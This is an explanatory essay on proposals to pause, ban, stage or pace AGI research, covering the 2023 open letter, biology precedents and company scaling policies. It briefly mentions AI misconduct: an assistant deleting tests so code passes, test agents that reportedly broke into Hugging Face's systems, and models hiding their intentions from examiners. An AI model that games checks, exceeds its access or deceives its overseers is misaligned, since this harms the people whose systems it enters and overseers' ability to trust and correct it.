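# Pausing, banning or staging AGI research: the main positions compared

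## What a pause, a moratorium, a ban and staged development are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. Several companies are trying to build one. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators, and lately the heads of those companies, have argued that this work should stop, slow down or proceed only in steps. Their proposals would last anywhere from a few weeks to forever, and would bind anyone from a single firm to every country. A plan that forbids training large new models may still let everyone use existing ones. People use the same few words for all these proposals, so two supporters of "a pause" may want quite different things.

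### The vocabulary

Authors set the bar for AGI at different levels. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most competent humans and cites a few writers who think AGI has already arrived. On the definition above, a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, debug its software and draft its contracts would be a candidate, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. The name causes some confusion because it can be read as "general-purpose" AI. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) gave the field's goal as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing, and the usual Chinese term for AGI allows the same reading. Today's chatbots are general-purpose in the sense that they will attempt almost anything, which is a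 much lower bar than doing most of it as well as a competent person.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains, such as a system that outdid the best specialists in drug design, litigation and military planning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that this term has no agreed definition either. The choice of words matters a lot in a law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their US bill, counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most authors would call a system that only matches us AGI, so a ban in those terms would reach much further than its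 title suggests. In *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes the House version as covering AI that *surpasses* human abilities in most fields, which is closer to ordinary usage.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is now far from the frontier. A rule about "frontier models" that sets no numerical threshold therefore covers different systems every year.

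Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests and the assistant deletes the tests, it has shown some skill but is badly aligned.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model that chose the experiments, wrote the training code and produced its own successor would be doing this. Using a model to write code faster does not qualify. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, although its model Claude already writes most of the code the company adds to its systems. Some researchers expect the process to accelerate itself and cause an "intelligence explosion", a very fast climb from AGI to superintelligence.

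Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Drafters of rules like it because developers can calculate it in advance and more of it has generally meant a more capable model. The House bill, for instance, generally treats a system as "advanced" once its training takes 10²⁵ operations. That would take over 300 years on one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, or less than twelve days on ten thousand such chips running at full speed. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that capability comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting one still allows progress through the other. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models. Under the House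 bill, the head of a new federal department would adjust the threshold every year.

### Five forms of restraint

From here on, each of the following words has one meaning, whatever the people who use it elsewhere may intend.

A pause stops work for a stated length of time. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, made the best-known request for one in an open letter in March 2023. It asked for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

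A moratorium is a stop that lasts until somebody meets a stated condition or an authority lifts it, so its length is unknown at the start. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, like the one Sanders and Casar want for superintelligence. In practice, a moratorium can come very close to a ban, because it becomes permanent if nobody can meet its condition.

In staged development, work continues by default, but developers may take each new step only once stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes this type of development. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a rule or safeguard takes effect.

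Pacing, the newest of these terms, means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has done the most to spread the term, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, reasonably find the term vague, since "slower" could mean a delay of two weeks or of ten years. They would tie it to specific research activities with specific thresholds.

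Public debate mostly ignores these distinctions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a second statement, calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support for doing it, which is a moratorium in the terms used here. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, and Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Roussel and colleagues call it a moratorium, but in their model of the decision that states face, each state chooses between racing and a "pause".

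The same confusion also appears in legislation and technical work. Sanders and Casar would "pause" advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules, which makes their pause a moratorium. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a moratorium on chip production that aims to "pause" production. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports a proposed "moratorium" on new AI data centres, while Fist and Khan refer to a recently proposed "ban" on them, apparently the same measure.

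These distinctions matter because an objection to one proposal may not apply to another. The objection that we would lose AI's benefits for good is a serious one against a ban but barely applies to a six-month pause. Nor does it count against a ban that six months is too short to achieve much. Russell had to address this confusion in 2023. Sharma (2025) quotes him as saying that some people thought the letter banned AI research, when it asked for a pause on developing and releasing still more powerful models so that regulation could catch up.

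### Which activity stops

Russell's correction concerns a second source of confusion, which is that "AI development" covers at least five activities. A government or a company can restrict any of them without restricting the others.

The first stage is basic research into new algorithms and training methods, which may need little more than a small cluster of chips to try out. Only a few proposals cover this stage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes the option of banning particular lines of algorithmic research. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime that would restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI and into distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites and could help a developer evade limits on large data centres.

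Proposals usually target training, which includes pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and fine-tuning is the later, much cheaper work of adapting it. A rule could stop pretraining and permit fine-tuning. The House bill would stop both for the systems it covers, and would also forbid developers from deploying any they had not yet released.

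A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model. Fist and Khan note that AI companies seem to keep their best models for internal use for weeks or even months before the public gets them. During that time, a new model can help build the next one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after a model's training ends before using it in research on future models. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

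Product regulation normally applies at public release, so that is the most familiar place for a rule. But a developer barred from releasing a model can still train it, study it and use it internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before training and before internal use among Amodei's proposals, which would move the first check much earlier.

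The last activity is building data centres and making the chips that fill them. *The Closing Window* proposes moving every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and tracking new chips to make sure they go nowhere else. People could still run existing models under this regime, because its designers do not consider those models catastrophically dangerous. Halting construction is a blunter measure, because it delays new computing capacity for hospitals and weather forecasters as well as for AGI. It also does nothing about chips already installed.

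The choice of activity can even change which of the five forms a measure belongs to. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. UA.News called this a pause in its headline, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay was something like an open-ended pause for that training run, but it was pacing for the company as a whole, because smaller-scale research continued.

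### Six questions to ask of any proposal

A label and an activity still leave a lot open. Six questions settle most of the rest.

1. What does it restrict? The answer should name the activity and the size or type of system.
2. What triggers it? It may be a date, an amount of training compute, a capability threshold or an actual disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns against waiting for signs of danger, on the ground that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.
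3. How long does it last? Proposals range from Anthropic's 14 days to for ever; *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a plan from 2024 for a treaty that would hold off superintelligence for two decades.
4. Whom does it bind? Anthropic's delay binds Anthropic. A treaty binds the states that sign it.
5. How does anyone check compliance? The usual word is verification: the means by which one party can tell that another is keeping to the restriction.
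6. What ends it? The exit condition is whatever must be true before the restriction can relax or lapse. An agency with its staff in place is easy to recognise. "Broad scientific consensus" is a good deal easier to argue about.

Here is an invented rule to try them on.

> No company in Country A or Country B may start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations once the national testing institute reports that a model can do a week of a research engineer's work unaided. Inspectors will read the job records of every data centre above 50 megawatts. The stop ends when the institute certifies a reliable test for hidden abilities in AI models, or after two years, whichever comes first.

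The rule restricts only the start of very large training runs, so research, smaller runs, internal use and release all continue. A company that began a very large run the day before the institute's report may also finish it. A capability threshold triggers the rule, which binds companies in two countries. It doesn't cover Country C or, as written, any laboratory that Country A's army runs for itself. Inspectors check compliance through job records, but only at large sites, so a firm that split its run among several 40-megawatt buildings might escape them. The rule ends when a certificate is issued or after two years, whichever comes first, which makes it a moratorium with a latest possible end date under the definitions above.

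Real proposals often leave several of these questions unanswered. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development. It said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, which partly answers the fourth and fifth questions. Scientific American judged the proposal short on specifics about the rest.

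### The reasons on each side

People who favour some form of restraint give six main reasons.

- An AI system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they never intended, and they might be unable to stop it.
- The abilities of AI models are growing faster than the methods for aligning, monitoring and securing them, and slower development would let safety work catch up.
- Criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use a powerful model to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.
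- Some of the possible harms, human extinction among them, would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake and correct it.
- A company or government with far better AI than everyone else could gain a degree of economic and political power that nothing else in society could check.
- The developers are taking this risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it; in the words of the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre, nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

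People can accept some of these reasons without supporting a stop. Amodei, for example, takes both misuse and loss of control seriously but opposes a pause. The main reasons against stopping follow.

- Every delay to AI also delays what it could bring, such as new cures for diseases and cheap robotic labour.
- Rivals who do not stop would overtake those who do, and Amodei's particular fear is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.
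- Regulators would struggle to define what they were forbidding, to detect violations, or to make a restriction hold across borders.
- The danger is remote or overstated, according to sceptics who doubt that AI can improve itself explosively, or who expect the slow business of procurement and production to hold back even brilliant inventions.

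## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and its precedents in biology

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, brought the argument about stopping AI to the general public in late March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

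### What the signatories asked for

Under the proposal, all AI laboratories would immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People could still use GPT-4, and developers could still train weaker systems. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

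The letter did not specify who would verify the pause or what condition would end a government moratorium. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", an omission that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whose research it cited, criticized in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A few days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a limit on training compute could be used, but gave no figure.

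The signatories' main reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs or replace us, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They also argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had said might be important at some point: independent review before training future systems, and limits on the growth of training compute for the most advanced projects.

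No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have delayed it very little, but it made no commitment to the letter's signatories. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Goudarzi (2023) reported in May that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit its signatories to stop any of their work.

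### Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to graded permission

The institute's main example of scientists halting their own work came from genetics. Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was making some with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes still worked there. Alarmed colleagues went to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice.

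In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA could go ahead after careful thought. The deferral was a moratorium, meant to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year, which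 set a date for reconsidering the moratorium. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine records that all of them complied.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. One participant, Philippe Kourilsky, quoted in *Trust in Science*, asked how anyone could find out how dangerous the experiments were without running some of them. The participants decided to let work resume behind barriers. Their two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, were to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match its strength to the estimated risk. They expected early estimates to be partly guesswork and planned to revise them as knowledge improved.

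The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976, which set two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment began at P1, ordinary good laboratory practice. P3 put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment began at EK1, a standard strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm such a strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

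Legislators proposed controls in those years but passed none. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its money, which seems to have been enough without legislation. Within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines could be amended. The principle of staged development had replaced the moratorium seven months after the letter, and detailed rules came two years after the letter.

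The United States followed a similar but slower course with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before paying for them. Privately funded laboratories were not legally required to stop.

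Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, counts both episodes among moratoria that authorities soon lifted, and contrasts them with moratoria that led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. To support its request for a six-month pause, the 2023 letter listed a few technologies on which society had "hit pause", but the bans on two of them, human cloning and editing the human germline (changes that children inherit), have never ended.

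### How well the comparison fits AI

Far fewer organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023 than could splice genes in 1974, which ought to make agreement easier. But the biologists who called for a pause were asking to stop their own work. Cohen and Boyer signed a letter against experiments with the technique they had developed, whereas the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter.

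The commercial stakes also differed. In 1974 gene splicing was largely academic work funded by public grants, and scientists who delayed it stood to lose some papers and perhaps a prize. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976. In 2023 the leading AI laboratories were already selling competing products, and no public body could control them by cancelling a grant.

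Violations of a pause look easier to detect in AI than in gene splicing, at least at first. Gene-splicing experiments fit on a laboratory bench, so compliance depended on scientists' consciences and on the committees that funded them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, which are hard to hide. In 2023, however, no authority was counting the chips, and this advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Barnett puts the price of 10²⁴ operations at around $1 million and notes that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945.

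The comparison is weakest on the hazard itself. Nobody had demonstrated the danger in either case, but the biologists could explain how harm might occur, because *E. coli* lives in the gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. That led them to a remedy, the weakened strain, and a way to test it. The Asilomar participants could end their moratorium because they knew roughly what a safer experiment looked like. Nobody in 2023 could have said what the AI equivalent of an EK2 strain would be. Barnett doubts that developers could prove a new system safe in six months, or perhaps even in decades, because one of the main fears is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination.

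### The debate of September 2023

The most detailed argument about the letter took place that September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one person to defend a plain six-month pause. He saw the letter as a compromise that people had signed to show support for something else.

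They disagreed about what to do instead. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen favoured stopping until governments had a regulator able to examine frontier models. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory wanted to save the pause until models were closer to being dangerous. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, and Holly Elmore argued that campaigners should take the case for stopping to the public. On the other side, Nora Belrose opposed any pause, Barnett opposed a long one, and Quintin Pope feared that regulation would concentrate AI in a few large corporations.

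### Overhang: what piles up while training stops

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, points out that most pause proposals would not restrict chip design. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ends suddenly, developers can use all of this improvement immediately, and AI advances in one large jump instead of many small steps. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, because researchers would have little time to notice a fault in one model before a much stronger one arrived.

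Ideas can also accumulate during a pause. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If we assume, in the objection's favor, that the same rate holds for language models and that the pause does not disrupt research at all, the overhang would grow as follows.

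| Length of pause | From better chips | From better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 100 times | 400 times |

So overhang is a weak objection to the six-month pause the institute asked for, but a much stronger one to a pause of several years. Even then, a developer who waits five years and then makes a 400-fold jump will normally end up no further along than it would have been by that date without the pause. But it will have skipped the intermediate models on which researchers might have found problems while they were still small. In exchange, everyone will have had five more years to prepare. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless on the present schedule will gladly accept that trade, while Belrose, who thinks alignment is going well, will not.

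The argument holds if chips and algorithms keep improving, developers can use the improvements at once, and the limit lifts in one go. It weakens if any of these conditions fails. If governments also stop chip factories from making more and better chips, the hardware part of the overhang disappears and only algorithmic improvements accumulate. A compute limit that falls as algorithms improve could offset those too, but at the nine-month rate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would need to drop to about 6 × 10²³ within three years to keep capability constant. By Barnett's figure, a run of that size cost less than $1 million in 2023, so inspectors would have many more sites to check.

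Lifting the limit gradually also helps, but growth would still be much faster than normal. After a ten-year pause, a five-year phase-out would have to release the 16-fold hardware gain accumulated during the pause, plus another fourfold gain from those five years. That is 64-fold growth in five years, or a doubling every ten months instead of the usual thirty. Belrose grants that a phase-out would make the jump less sudden but doubts that politicians would manage one carefully.

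A known end date makes an overhang worse. A company that knows it may train again in October can spend the summer building data centres and collecting data, while one that cannot tell whether a regulator will ever approve its next model has less reason to invest. Holden Karnofsky (2023) raised a related concern in *We're not ready*, that campaigners for a full stop might get only a temporary ban on large training runs. If the ban did not restrict work on chips, algorithms and post-training improvements, progress would be extraordinarily fast once it ended.

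### Who stops and who carries on

Another objection is that only the careful would stop. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post from 2023, applies this to commercial competition, arguing that freezing the field at GPT-4's level would let OpenAI's competitors catch up, and that some of those competitors employed people who had signed the call. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, and the governments of those countries to take the chance to get ahead.

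The institute replied that the pause covered only the largest training runs, that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The last point is probably right, but it weakens the hope of getting much done in the same six months. Manheim gave a better answer in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. He wanted immediate national regulation as a prelude to an international agreement that would cover other countries, rather than a few countries stopping and waiting. Belrose did not believe the agreement would follow, and whether rival states would keep to one is a separate, large question.

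The anonymous researcher's plan is to time the pause so that it ends before rivals catch up. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years. The problem, he says, is that we might not know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Another argument for a late pause is that researchers would have better models to study. Belrose thought this decisive. Engineers seldom get a complicated system right the first time, so they need to build, observe and correct. A pause would leave them testing ideas on GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already. She regarded the years before 2020, when nobody had a general language model to study, as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers spent those years on theory and philosophical argument, and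 in her view produced little of use and some misleading ideas.

Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had held up. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes objected, more seriously, that a model trained to behave nicely towards the people who control it may have other goals, so GPT-4's good behaviour proved little. The signatories had wanted researchers to spend the pause making existing systems more interpretable and robust, and GPT-4 had been out for two weeks and was barely understood.

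Later events supported arguments on both sides. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written by a supporter of pausing, describes how quickly optimism about alignment faded afterwards. That counts against Belrose's claim that alignment was going well. But nobody could have observed this behaviour in GPT-4, which supports her view that some problems appear only in stronger models.

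### The harms already present

Mitchell's objections went well beyond the vague threshold. She and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, answered the letter in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines and drew attention away from people whom AI companies were already harming, such as artists whose work the companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products do.

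The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". This is fair as a description of the letter's policy proposals, which included liability for harm caused by AI and ways of marking synthetic media. DAIR's statement supported the latter. But DAIR was right about the pause itself, because a halt to training new models does nothing for an artist whose pictures have already been used to train one.

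### A request for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, declined to sign for the opposite reason. In TIME, on the day the letter was released, he called six months better than nothing but said that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He also argued that humanity would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on computing power for training as algorithms improved.

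He argued that members should be willing to enforce the agreement by airstrike if a country outside it built a large cluster, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes, which he denied. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

Barnett's essay is largely about what it would take to maintain such a moratorium. He argues that as training gets cheaper, more people could break the rule, until only something like a global police state could enforce it. Alexander thinks the worry about dictatorship is silly. He argues that global treaties usually fail because states refuse to sign or the terms do not work, and he expects any pause to be temporary.

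In the comments under her post, Belrose estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment, and a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a global pause worked. On those figures, the pause is the much greater danger. Yudkowsky considered extinction the obvious outcome of carrying on, and on that view almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. After the debate, Manheim was convinced that most of the disagreement was about what will happen and hardly any of it was about values. He found that heartening, because there would be more and more evidence about how AI systems behave.

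## Staged development: company rules that tie each step to safeguards

In September 2023, about when a six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published a commitment under which it would keep training larger models, but stop at a stated point if it did not have the right safeguards by then.

The argument for developing AI in stages starts from the fact that nobody in 2023 could settle how soon AI would become dangerous. A pause holds back development from the first day, even if the danger is remote. A conditional rule makes developers stop only when their AI shows a specified dangerous ability. If the danger is remote, the rule barely affects them for years, and if it is close, the rule should stop them in time. People who disagree about the timing can therefore support the same rule. But the rule works only if they agree on what counts as a dangerous ability, somebody notices it before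 it does harm, and the developer actually stops.

OpenAI tried a simple form of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version in February and three larger ones by November, having found no strong evidence of misuse along the way. OpenAI had already trained the model, so the stages controlled only who could have it. In February 2023, in a statement on planning for AGI, the company extended the idea to a series of models. It would release successively stronger systems so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes, and it would become more cautious as AGI approached. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint board that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability, starting with GPT-4. As OpenAI acknowledged that October, the board made decisions about deployment,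 not about whether to train a model.

### Anthropic's original rule

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy extended the stages to training. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and placed its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).

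A model would reach the next capability threshold, ASL-3, if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or if it showed a low level of autonomy.

Anthropic had to test for this each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Under the policy, a model passed only if one with six times its effective compute would probably still fall below the threshold. Because the next test came after a fourfold increase, training should not have pushed a model past the threshold between tests.

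A model that crossed the threshold required tighter security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and controls on use that would withstand determined attempts at misuse. If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model until they were.

If a half-trained model had begun giving biology students usable help with a pathogen, Anthropic would have had to stop training until it had secured the weights, and could not have released the model until its filters proved effective. This moratorium would have had a much clearer exit condition than any in the open letter, and the developer could have met it by its own efforts. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It went ahead with the release because the safeguards were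 ready.

### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general pledge to stop. Earlier versions required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. From October 2024 there was one exception: Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

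The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither users backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic checks of its models' alignment, but it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

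Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until it can too.

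This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it is the one Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. Readers noticed that a general right to stop was missing, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. It had always had that freedom, but the 2023 policy had made pausing an obligation.

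Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two kinds of document. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade its own progress and try not to lower goals merely because it failed to reach them. By April it reported meeting two of the goals, one of which was to launch its more ambitious security projects.

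Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain how its models could cause a catastrophe, what protections it has, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Outsiders now learn much more than they did before, but Anthropic has largely replaced a limit on its actions with a requirement to explain them.

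### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
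| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

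At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model and suitable security while it develops one. At Critical, it also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so the framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had. The company expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI has since taken a similar position on recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as opposing a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely".

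OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It then assesses the safeguards and advises senior management, which makes the decision, overseen by a board committee.

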